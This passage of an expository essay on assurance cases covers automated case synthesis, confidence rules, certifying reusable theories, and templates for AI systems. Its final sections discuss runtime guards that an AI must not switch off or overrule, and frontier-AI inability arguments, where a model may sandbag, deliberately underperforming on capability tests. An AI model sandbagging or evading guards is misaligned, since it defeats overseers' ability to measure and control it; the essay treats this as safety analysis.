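1. The top claim, that the door software meets the customer's needs, matches only "capture and implement", which creates two subclaims.
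2. The subclaim about capturing the needs matches only "capture". The traceability table and the consistency report support two of the three new subclaims. Nothing supports the claim that the requirements are complete, and there is no other template to try, so the tool reports a gap.
3. The subclaim that the software implements its requirements matches both "proof" and "testing". The tool tries "proof" first. The precondition is true and the proof report supports one subclaim, but nothing in the evidence or the library supports the reliability of the proof tool. This is a dead end.
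4. The tool removes the proof branch and tries "testing". The coverage report and the test log support both of its subclaims.

The finished case has eight claims and one gap. The gap and the dead end are both claims without support, but the tool reports only the gap because it found a way round the dead end. This may hide a useful option from the developers, who might prefer the argument from proof if the proof tool's supplier could provide evidence of the tool's reliability within a week.

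Bloomfield's design includes checks for unused evidence and unused components. In this example, the evidence check would list the proof report, and an engineer who looked into why it was unused would soon find the abandoned branch.

A search also needs a way to stop. One of the HARDENS theories relies on implementation being transitive, meaning that if the code implements the design and the design implements the requirements, then the code implements the requirements. Both subclaims have the same form as the parent claim, so a search without a restriction could keep dividing them forever. One solution is to require the middle item to come strictly between the other two in the order of development. The design is the only item between the code and the requirements, so the search can divide the claim only once.

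### Choosing among thousands of cases

The door example had only one real choice. If a case has ten claims and three templates suit each of them, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements. At ten minutes each, one person would need about five years of full-time work to read them all.

Bloomfield suggests generating all the cases that satisfy some constraint and selecting one by its cost or by a measure of how hard it is for people to follow. Confidence could be another criterion. For this, Varadarajan and colleagues favour a cautious rule that estimates the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about its subclaims and side-claim. With invented figures, the two ways to show that the door software implements its requirements might compare like this:

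| | Testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the first subclaim | 2% | 0.5% |
| Doubt about the second subclaim | 1% | 1% |
| Doubt about the side-claim | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total doubt | 8% | 2% |
| Further work | None | 30 days to assess the proof tool |

Testing costs less, but proof gives more confidence. Each argument has two subclaims and a side-claim, so counting boxes would not separate them, though many readers would find the proof harder to follow. Somebody has to decide which criterion matters most, and that will probably depend on what could happen if the door failed.

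If the choices are independent, software can find the case that takes the least work without generating all 59,049, by comparing three estimates for each of ten claims, or thirty in all. But claims often share work. Suppose that testing takes four days per claim, while static analysis takes one day per claim plus 20 days to assess the analysis tool once. For a single claim, testing takes four days and static analysis takes 21, so a program that considered the claims one at a time would choose testing every time, for a total of 40 days. Using static analysis for all ten would take 30. Conflicts between theories, such as a mismatch of assurance levels, also prevent software from treating each claim separately.

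Varadarajan and colleagues plan to extend synthesis to alternative designs of the system, so that developers could see which would be easier to assure before building one.

### Contracts and the AACE tool

Another way to limit the search is to divide it into parts that affect one another only in known ways. *Hierarchical Contract-Based Synthesis for Assurance Cases* (2022) does this with contracts like those in the wheel loader example. Its library contains refinement relations, which record that a network of smaller contracts can replace a larger one.

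Nuzzo (2024), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, gives the definitions, in which a contract's assumptions A and guarantees G are both sets of possible behaviours. Contract 1 refines contract 2 if

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

The first condition means that contract 1 applies in every situation where contract 2 applies. The second means that contract 1 allows no behaviour that contract 2 forbids. Suppose a contract requires an aircraft door to open within five seconds when the supply is between 24 and 30 volts. A motor that opens the door within three seconds at anything from 20 to 32 volts has a contract that refines that one.

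Two contracts combine into a contract with

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂ and G = G₁ ∩ G₂

where ¬G₁ contains all the behaviours outside G₁. If a battery with no assumptions of its own guarantees between 24 and 30 volts, the motor's assumption about voltage is always true while the battery keeps its guarantee. The formula therefore removes the assumption from the combined contract, and the rest of the aircraft no longer has to provide the right voltage.

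In an assurance case, contracts can express the claims and premises, and a refinement relation acts as an argument step. Experts put relations they trust into the library, and the software combines them. Contracts can make the search much smaller by letting the software search groups of claims separately. If the ten claims in the earlier example form two groups of five, each group has 3⁵ = 243 arrangements. If a contract states everything that one group needs from the other, the software can examine 486 arrangements instead of 59,049. The saving disappears if the contract omits a connection between the groups, such as their reliance on the same analysis tool.

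The Automated Assurance Case Environment (AACE), which Nuzzo worked on with colleagues, applies these ideas to aerospace certification. A companion paper, *Computer-Aided Generation of Assurance Cases* (2023), uses argument patterns and confidence patterns. The software fills in the patterns from the system's specification and evaluates the resulting cases against the available evidence. It calculates confidence with a Bayesian network, a probability model of how doubt about one statement affects others.

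Nuzzo reports that the software generated more than 100,000 arguments in less than 100 minutes for an industrial case study. Whether these were complete cases or parts of cases, computing time need not be an obstacle. The figure doesn't show how many of the arguments would convince an assessor or how many differ in ways that matter. Reading them all at one a minute would take a person about 200 eight-hour days, so a ranking method has to be good enough that people can ignore almost everything below the top few.

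Varadarajan and colleagues consider both AACE and Clarissa, their own toolset, better than AdvoCATE at synthesis and at giving claims a precise meaning. They rate Clarissa higher than AACE for its treatment of defeaters and its more advanced logic. These are the developers' own judgements, but an independent assessor could compare the cases that AACE and Clarissa produce for ArduCopter, since Nuzzo's group has also run AACE on that aircraft.

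### Updating a case after a change

Developers may change modern software several times a day, and each change can affect the assurance case. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) treats building the case as part of development and verification, in which many tools produce evidence that somebody has to organise. The Evidential Tool Bus connects these tools. Varadarajan and colleagues linked the Synthesis Assistant to it for their demonstration with a vulnerable version of log4j, a library for recording what a program does.

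After the simulated update, the new analysis results invalidated a property called "log4j no resource leak". Other tools stored the new evidence in GitHub and its description in a database called RACK, and reported what had changed since the previous set of evidence. The Synthesis Assistant then generated a small defeater case, starting from the affected claim. The software attached this case to the claim, which turned red in the diagram.

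From there, the engineers could remove the dependency and run the analyses again, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The property's name is a little puzzling, because a search for resource leaks probably would not find the flaw Log4j is best known for. That flaw, discovered in 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's computers, whereas a resource leak occurs when a program opens something, such as a file or a network connection, and fails to close it. Varadarajan and colleagues do not specify which vulnerability they meant. That detail would matter a great deal for a real update, because the process can react only to faults that one of its analyses detects.

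The demonstration shows that the tools can carry a bad result from the code to the right claim. Because the team planned the fault, the demonstration doesn't show how many unplanned faults the process would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

Attaching a defeater was also safer than generating the case again. Suppose the library has a second template for the same security claim, based on a test in which specialists tried to break into the system and failed. After the update, a search for supporting evidence alone would reject the static analysis, which no longer supported the claim, and use last month's break-in test instead. The claim would still appear well supported, even though the developers now had evidence that it was false. A tool that regenerates cases therefore needs to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that contradicts the claim.

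### Problems with libraries and evidence

When a search fails to find a complete case, it may be unclear whether the system is unsafe, its developers haven't collected the right evidence, or the library lacks a suitable template. HARDENS needed additions to handle the difference between generated and handwritten code, and Bloomfield still recorded doubts about the requirements for the handwritten parts, such as the user interface.

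Searching a template library will probably work least well for new technology. Shankar and colleagues point out that establishing a general result, such as the soundness of an analysis tool, takes more effort, but that many projects can share that effort. This gives people a reason to write theories for common methods first. A team with an unusual design will find fewer templates, even though assessors will probably want to examine its case more closely.

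The search also depends on having claims in formal language. In 2024, Bloomfield put the accuracy of language models at translating claims into this form at about 96%, but in his later test on 285 claims, the translations preserved the meaning of only 87%. An error in the top claim is the most serious, because the software then builds the whole case for the wrong claim. It is also the easiest to prevent, since a person has only one sentence to check. An error lower down may only stop a claim from matching its evidence, making the tool report a gap that doesn't exist.

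A more awkward problem is that the search ends soonest where evidence already exists. In the door example, the tool chose testing because the test reports were on file, without checking whether testing was the better method. The tool can also leave out evidence that is bad for the system. If the test log contained a failure, it would no longer fit the testing template. If the library also had a template based on years of trouble-free use in other aircraft, the tool would use the service record and leave the log out.

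The check for unused evidence would help here, provided that somebody asks why each item was unused. Software could also search for a case *against* the top claim. ASCE already exports the opposite of the top claim as a query for s(CASP), and a synthesis tool could use that as a query too. This would work only if the library contained templates for showing that a system is unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an assurance case can express the reasons why a system is safe, but those reasons have to come from the design. A search through a large template library may find an argument that the designers never had in mind. If they do not deliberately maintain the properties that the argument relies on, the next design change could easily remove those properties.

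This is a particular risk when people write the case after the system is finished, as Bloomfield did for HARDENS. He had to reconstruct the developers' reasoning, which he says is always hard. Some of the usual evidence did not exist, but there were instructions for producing it. He assumed for the study that somebody could follow them, which was reasonable in a demonstration that was never meant to decide whether the system was fit for use. In a real case, the software would have to distinguish a report from the instructions for producing one.

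### Does writing a case build understanding?

A generated case may be correct even though nobody understands it well. Bloomfield approaches this problem by asking what people gain from the struggle to write a case. He calls the struggle "type 1" if people produce a good case because of it, and "type 2" if they produce a good case despite it, meaning the effort didn't help.

Searching hundreds of documents for the right test report is probably type 2, and few people would miss doing it. Deciding how to divide a claim may be type 1. Bloomfield notes that even editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, an engineer who struggles to explain in a sentence why the door tests are sufficient may realise that none of them checks the fault log. If software writes the sentence, the engineer loses that chance to notice the gap.

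The safety principles of Britain's nuclear regulator support this concern. As Bloomfield presents them, an organisation uses a safety case to show that it understands its plant. If so, it matters who or what writes the case, because automation can produce the document without the understanding it is supposed to show.

Bloomfield also replies that reviewers should put the effort that synthesis saves into understanding the theories, judging whether each is relevant and valid for the system, and deciding how far to trust the tools. He calls the rest of the work "knitting". Bloomfield and Rushby's "theory view", a summary that lists the theories in a case and the models they apply to, is meant to help reviewers do this. Ten theories are much easier to discuss than a diagram with hundreds of boxes, and Bloomfield expects the benefit to grow with the size of the case.

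The loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 gives some support to this reply. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, 90 seconds after refuelling in the air, because leaking fuel had met a hot air duct close to a fuel tank. All fourteen people on board died. People had written a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier, but the effort of writing it had not led them to see the danger. The official investigation found that a properly done safety case would have prevented the loss. Shankar and colleagues argue that the case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and sources of ignition apart.

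A good template might have done better by creating a claim for every hot duct near a fuel tank, since the claim for this duct would have had no evidence. But the software would first have needed a description of the aircraft that included the distances between its ducts and tanks. Without that description, the software would have quickly produced another large document that missed the hazard.

The reply is also more convincing for assessors than for developers. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers have to explore every aspect of the system and its assurance, while assessors should understand the main reasons why the system is safe and examine some areas in depth, but need not repeat the developers' work. A short list of theories is a good place for assessors to start. Developers learn mostly about their own system from writing a case, and a list of general theories would not teach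 them that.

This suggests giving the developers more to do than approve the result. They could write the top few levels of the argument themselves and let the software build the repetitive parts below. Or they could list their own defeaters before they see the generated case, so that the software's list does not limit what they think of. Either approach would reduce the time saved. Nobody yet knows by how much, or whether either would preserve the understanding Bloomfield has in mind.

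The objections he lists to his own approach include the lack of studies of how people review cases with such tools and the difficulty of understanding the theories. An experiment could ask one group of engineers to write a case by hand and another to select and review a generated one. The researchers would then describe a change to the system, such as a new processor or a different supplier for the door motor, and ask both groups which claims were now in doubt, without letting them consult the documents.

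## How much confidence passes from the theory to the case

An assessor of an ordinary assurance case has to consider every node. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that pre-certified theories can spare the assessor much of this work. The assessor still examines which theories the developers chose, how they arranged them and the "glue logic" that joins them, but does not re-examine the nodes that came from a pre-certified template. To keep the glue logic small, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing even the new parts of a case as reusable theories first.

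Suppose the developers of the aircraft door software apply a pre-certified theory of MC/DC testing. The theory's reviewers have already decided that coverage can justify a claim about unreachable code. The developers still have to show three things:

- The theory has a trustworthy origin, and its reviewers examined the version that the developers are using.
- The theory suits the door software. It might require engineers to measure coverage on the executable code, for example. If they measured it on the source code, the theory does not support their claim, however high the coverage.
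- The evidence is relevant and has enough weight. The coverage report must be about this program, and it must be unlikely that a program with unreachable code would have produced the same report.

### Adding up the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby express confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. Here are some invented doubts for the door software:

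| Premise | Doubt |
|---|---|
| S₁: the tests achieved full MC/DC coverage | 0.01 |
| S₂: the tests ran on the finished program | 0.02 |
| S₃: the tested copy behaves like the copy that will fly | 0.01 |
| W: the theory is sound and suits this software | 0.02 |

The parent claim C is that the software has no unreachable code. Because the step is deductive, C can be false only if at least one of the four premises is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Writing d for doubt, this gives the sum-of-doubts rule:

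d(C) ≤ d(S₁) + d(S₂) + d(S₃) + d(W) = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06

Confidence in C is therefore at least 94%. The rule works even if the premises depend on one another. If they were independent, the probability that all four are true would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the cautious rule gives nearly the same result when the doubts are small.

The rule requires a deductive step. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed it for non-deductive steps, but such a step is missing a premise, and the sum omits the doubt about that premise.

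### Which doubts pre-certification reduces

Suppose that, of the 0.02 doubt in side-claim W, 0.015 is about whether the theory is sound and 0.005 is about whether it suits the door software. Pre-certification can reduce only the 0.015. If a thorough review cuts it to 0.001, the total doubt falls from 0.06 to 0.046. Even a perfect theory would leave 0.045, because reviewing the theory cannot establish which program the engineers tested.

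In this example, the developers would gain more by repeating the tests on the finished program, if that removed the 0.02 doubt about S₂. Bloomfield and Rushby think such comparisons are the main use of the numbers, and they attach little significance to the absolute values.

A theory can still help with the other terms by requiring better evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) models a test campaign with a Bayesian network. Under its first set of assumptions, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, largely because the test oracle is unreliable. The paper then adds a requirement that engineers have judged the specification testable before testing begins. With this requirement, a correct system passes 99.5% of the time and an incorrect one 13%, so a correct system is about 7.5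 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, up from about 3 times. The paper acknowledges that these figures are invented, but whoever writes a testing theory could do this analysis once and make testability a precondition for everyone who uses it.

Summing the doubts also overcounts doubt about a theory that is used more than once. If an airliner's case applies the MC/DC theory to ten programs, the rule adds the 0.015 doubt about the theory's soundness ten times, for a total of 0.15. But the theory is either sound or unsound, so this doubt should be counted only once. The error is conservative because it overstates the total doubt, but it could still lead developers to replace one good theory with ten weaker arguments if they estimated the doubts about those arguments carelessly.

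### Why the rule is no longer the general recommendation

The sum-of-doubts rule soon becomes useless in a large case, because the doubt about the top claim is the sum of the doubts about all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate what happens if each step has four premises and every premise at the bottom has a doubt of 0.01. The doubt is 0.04 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.64 after three. After four it reaches the maximum of 1, so the calculation gives no confidence in the top claim.

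The rule can also make a worse argument look better. If the developers of the door software deleted the claim that the tests ran on the finished program, the total would fall from 0.06 to 0.04. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the step would no longer be deductive, so somebody would have to repair the argument before calculating anything.

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper on confidence, saying that they no longer recommend the sum of doubts, or the product of confidences, for general use. Their newer method depends on *why* the subclaims support the parent claim. With confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three subclaims, it can give very different results:

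| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of circumstances | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole claim in an independent way | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can thus leave a doubt of 45% or 0.3%, depending on the rule, so choosing the right rule matters far more than deciding whether a subclaim deserves 0.85 or 0.9. A theory's author knows why the subclaims are there, and so is well placed to choose the rule and record it in the template. For the MC/DC step, where every premise is necessary, the sum of doubts is still a suitable rule.

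*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a chain in which the parent claim is that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within a week. For this to happen, people must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. The estimated confidences in these stages are 48%, 81% and 56%. Summing the doubts gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence in the parent claim, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the product is exact here, because each estimate assumes that the previous stage succeeded.

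A weighted average can overstate confidence in the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system with two hazards, and assign 60% of the risk to the first alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the weighted average is 90.5%, which is a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to cope with whichever circumstances it meets. But if the parent claim is that the system copes with *all* of them, its probability cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three confidences.

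The new method always multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim. If the side-claim about the theory has a confidence of 98%, confidence in the parent claim cannot exceed 98%, no matter how many subclaims there are or how strong they are. The theory's quality and its fit to the system therefore limit how much confidence it can pass to the case.

### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

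In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Proponents had usually supported their method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed it to see whether the answer remained plausible. Their summary lists counterexamples for nine of the methods, although Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve gave implausible results.

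One counterexample has about twenty subclaims. Confidence is high in nineteen and very low in one, but many methods still give high confidence in the parent claim. Another starts with two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Dividing the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. In a third, confidence that the list of hazards is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system is safe drops only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

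Bloomfield and Rushby answer that these methods are meant to assess both an argument's soundness and its strength with one calculation. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first, and nobody would accept an argument as sound with only 0.01% confidence in a side-claim. They consider the ten-way division contrived, since ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. For the hazard list, their method multiplies 90% confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the list, giving 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9% and 76.5% if it is 85%.

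The reply deals well with the extreme cases, but less well with a subclaim that people accept with some hesitation. If nineteen equally important subclaims have a confidence of 99% and the twentieth has 70%, the average is 97.6%. An assessor who saw only that average would not know that one subclaim was weak. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the older rules as a supplementary warning. Here the doubts would add up to 49%, most of it from the weak subclaim.

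Graydon and Holloway also ask for controlled experiments or historical studies that show whether the numbers are trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report provides derivations and worked examples but no such study. They acknowledge that survey and interview participants showed little enthusiasm for reducing their judgement to a number.

Effort is another obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models how the work grows with the size of the argument. It compares Certus with two other methods, one based on Bayesian networks and one on Dempster–Shafer theory (a way of combining uncertain evidence). Certus requires the most complex decisions in the worst case but takes the least effort on average.

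### When many cases share a theory

Even a modest level of confidence can be valuable. Let c be confidence that a system has no critical fault, and f the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the probability of n demands without a critical failure as

c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If c is 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing critically, even over the hundred million or more flights that one type of airliner may make. But if regulators approve ten types at this level, one of them will probably have a critical fault. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also rely on test flights and experience in service.

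A shared theory can leave that average of one in ten unchanged while making it much more likely that all the cases are unsound. Suppose first that ten cases have independent weaknesses, each with a 10% chance of making its case unsound. The chance that all ten are unsound is one in ten billion. Now suppose that all the doubt is about one theory that every case uses. The expected number of unsound cases is still one, but the chance that all ten are unsound is one in ten.

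If the case were unsound, the regulator would lose its reason for believing the claim for every aircraft type at once, although the flaw in the case would not itself make any aircraft unsafe.

Sharing a theory also has an advantage, because more people examine a popular theory. If their scrutiny reduced the shared doubt from 10% to 1%, the expected number of unsound cases would fall from 1 to 0.1. A failure in one aircraft type could also reveal a flaw that affects the other nine, provided somebody knows which theories they use.

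Developers can protect a case by supporting an important claim with two different theories. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. With 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse, overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. This seems too severe, because even if the methods overlapped completely, the 95% from testing would remain.

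Independence between theories is hard to establish. Theories of testing and static analysis may have different authors but make the same assumption about how a compiler translates source code. If that assumption is false, both theories may fail.

### Revising and recalling a theory

When someone finds a flaw in a theory, its owners need to work out how the correction affects existing cases that use it. Clarifying the explanation doesn't change those cases, but adding a precondition means each one needs another check. If the inference itself is wrong, all those cases need another way to support the claim.

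Linking every case to the latest version would be risky, because an approved argument could change without review. Keeping each case on the version its assessors approved makes the argument stable but may leave a known error in it. It is safer to record the approved version and notify the case's owners of every correction, so that they can decide whether to adopt it.

Defeaters are a practical way to do this. The theory's owners could issue a defeater describing the flaw, and each project could attach it to the steps that use the theory. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the defeater, if confirmed, leaves the affected claim and those above it unsupported. The Clarissa tools could then show how far the problem extends in each case.

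Some flaws will be small enough to accept as residual risks. Bloomfield and Rushby call a risk minor if it is tolerable alone but could become significant in large numbers. Their example is unresolved static analysis results, of which ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. A flaw in a shared theory could be minor in each of a hundred cases, and someone who assesses only one case would not see the total.

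Aviation already has a recall system for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the FAA issues Airworthiness Directives that require operators to correct or work around a fault. In extreme cases it grounds a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 because of battery problems. They also cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. A similar system for theories would need a register of the cases that use each version and someone with the authority to demand a response.

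### Who would certify theories

Bloomfield and Rushby expect some theories to become generally accepted through wide use, and they do not name an organisation that would certify theories. Elsewhere, they say they hope that communities will develop theories, assess them in advance with Assurance 2.0 methods, and use them to supplement or replace standards. In their October 2024 summary, they give standards bodies the job of delivering theories.

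General acceptance alone is weak evidence. If fifty projects use a theory because earlier projects used it, perhaps only the first project examined it. Certification should therefore leave a record of who reviewed which version of the theory, what doubts they considered and which kinds of system they accepted it for.

Standards bodies are experienced in reaching agreement and publishing revisions, but the history of safety cases gives a reason for caution. As Graydon and Holloway recount, a British committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. The rules also took so long to make that they were often out of date by the time they took effect or soon afterwards. Britain introduced safety cases partly to make operators assess their own risks. A library of official theories could again encourage unthinking compliance and fall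 out of date.

Publishing the reasons would help an engineer notice that a theory assumes coverage of the executable code and that this assumption is false for the door software. That would be much harder with a bare list of objectives. But an engineer who knows that a theory is certified has less incentive to read it.

Regulators already decide whether to approve systems, and could also certify theories if they are independent enough. Discussing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Bloomfield and Rushby describe FAA oversight as weak and possibly captured by the industry, and conclude that their own methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture. An organisation that sells a testing tool would know the tool's method well, but should not be the only reviewer of a theory that recommends the tool.

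### Evidence that reuse helps

Greenwell and colleagues' three industrial examples showed that real safety cases contain bad reasoning. Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are, and they do not show whether templates would have prevented them. Bloomfield and Rushby intend the strict form of Assurance 2.0 to exclude most fallacies "by construction". That is plausible for a missing subclaim or a circular argument, but less so for a word used with two meanings. A template containing that fallacy would copy it into every case that used the template.

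The main demonstrations of templates, such as the Toronto group's pump case and Varadarajan and colleagues' ArduCopter case, show that people can build assurance cases from templates. They were not controlled studies, so they don't show that such cases contain fewer errors or take less time to build than cases built without templates.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report and their earlier paper on confidence do not measure any saving in review effort either. Diemert and Weber's model estimates the cost of calculating confidence, not the effort saved in review.

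A simple calculation shows what researchers would need to measure. Suppose that reviewing a theory takes R days, reviewing a subcase written from scratch takes b days, and checking one application of the theory takes a days. After n uses, the theory has saved

n(b − a) − R

days. If R is 30, b is 5 and a is 2, the theory pays for itself after ten uses. If checking each application takes four days instead of two, it needs thirty uses. Any recall adds further work for every case.

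The saving therefore depends heavily on a, the time it takes to check that a theory fits. That check may be quick when a precondition concerns a file format, but it could take much longer when nobody has written the precondition down, as with the dependence on GPS in Ladkin and Littlewood's example.

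## Templates for AI systems

The theory of MC/DC testing relies on people having written the aircraft door software to meet requirements. If a branch of the code matches no requirement, an engineer can find it and ask what it is for. A neural network has no such branches. Its developers choose the data and the training method, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on the training examples. No weight corresponds to a requirement. Tests could exercise every line of the program that runs the network and still reveal almost nothing about how the network will behave.

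Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting an AI system after it is built, because the system lacks the structure and design that could supply them. This is a serious problem for templates, because a template for arguing that a neural network has some property is unjustified if nobody can explain why the network should have it.

More testing cannot easily make up for this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, estimate that if a system runs for n hours without a failure and the assessors know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n is only about 50%. Testing to the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. With conventional software, if knowledge of the design already makes assessors 95% confident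 that there are no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure after the same test. For a neural network, they lack the analysis that would justify that confidence.

### Guards and bounded conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer is to rely on the network as little as possible by using a guard, a separate component that checks the system's behaviour while it runs and steps in when something is wrong. In their example, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft, which is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted area. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary.

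A template for this argument could have parameters for the AI component A, the guard G, the permitted area B and the environment E. The top claim would be that the aircraft is safe in E, with three subclaims:

- G always knows the aircraft's position accurately enough.
- G can keep the aircraft inside B from any state it can reach.
- A cannot switch off or overrule G.

A side-claim would state that staying inside B is enough for safety. The theory behind the template would be ordinary navigation and control engineering. Since no subclaim depends on how A makes its decisions, engineers could retrain A without changing the argument.

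This works less well for a self-driving car, because the guard needs the positions of pedestrians, and detecting them usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, so it never worked out her path. A guard that used the same classifications would have had the same problem. A simple emergency brake could work without machine learning, but it would brake abruptly and would not prevent every kind of accident.

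Developers could also use two different perception systems. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million demands. However, Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to establish that independence, and some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

Another option is to restrict the operating conditions. A shuttle bus on its own track, away from other traffic, doesn't need sophisticated perception, though it is also less useful. In a template, this restriction means choosing a narrower value for the environment E. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would let developers argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete.

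Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They consider it intractable to make an opaque model itself reliably do what people want (alignment). But they accept that a general-purpose language model is hard to guard, because correct answers are hard to specify. A model can also cause harm without failing, for example by helping a criminal break into a power station as requested. For such harms, developers have often used a different argument.

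### The inability argument

In an inability argument, developers claim that a model is safe enough in some respect because it cannot do the harmful task, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case as a list of capability "red lines" with evidence that the model crosses none of them, but cautions that it might not be sufficient or sound. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute used CAE notation to write a detailed version for cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* later applied Assurance 2.0 to their template.

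These are its main parameters, with the values in their example:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Model and deployment | The model that the developer wants to release, and the form of release |
| Threat actor | A technical non-expert |
| Type of attack | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| Target | Critical national infrastructure |
| Level the actor must not reach | Cybersecurity apprentice |
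| Proxy tasks | Two sets of exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them |
| Threshold | The score that corresponds to an apprentice |
| Evaluation setup | Automated tests with human oversight |

A proxy task is a test that stands in for the real attack. Here the tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the text or doesn't.

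The argument first divides attacks into known and novel kinds. The branch for known attacks then leads down to the test results. Each claim in the table below rests on the claim in the next row, and the last rests on the results themselves:

| Claim | Side-claim for the step | A doubt to address |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Known and novel attacks cover all attacks | A novel attack may do harm before anyone can respond |
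| Known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | The developers have chosen the right combinations of actor, attack and target | Some methods of attack are secret |
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | The tasks and thresholds represent the real attack | Evaluators may prefer tasks that the model fails |
| The model cannot reach the threshold on the tasks | The evaluation setups suit the risk | A model that runs as an agent may do better than a person who chats with it |
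| The model cannot reach the threshold in this setup | The tests brought out its full ability | Attackers may have better training data than the evaluators |

Most of the work is in two of these side-claims. Without the branches, the argument is:

1. If the model could give a non-expert this much help, it could reach the threshold on the proxy tasks.
2. If it could reach the threshold, the tests would have shown it.
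3. The tests did not show it.
4. Therefore the model cannot give a non-expert this much help.

The reasoning is deductive, so the conclusion depends on whether the first three statements are true. The third is a test result, and the first two are the preconditions that a theory would have to justify.

The first requires the proxy tasks to cover the risk. Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the tasks, but note that study volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation. Whatever threshold is chosen, the statement could also be false if a model did poorly on the tasks but could explain an existing hacking tool clearly enough for a beginner to use it.

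The second requires the evaluators to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model may do badly because its instructions were poor or it lacked a tool such as a web browser. At the most demanding standard, evaluators keep improving the prompts, the tools and the model's training for the task until further effort brings little gain. A model may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on successful solutions to the tasks, because this should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. They acknowledge that this can fail, for example if the solutions differ too much from how the model would do the task.

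Developers can limit the work by testing at least the easiest attacks, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is more plausible for people than for models, because an attack that is hard for people, such as one that involves reading a million lines of code, might be easy for a model.

Novel attacks need a separate argument because developers cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. The template instead requires the developer to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline if necessary. The last step is impossible for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

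### When the model becomes capable

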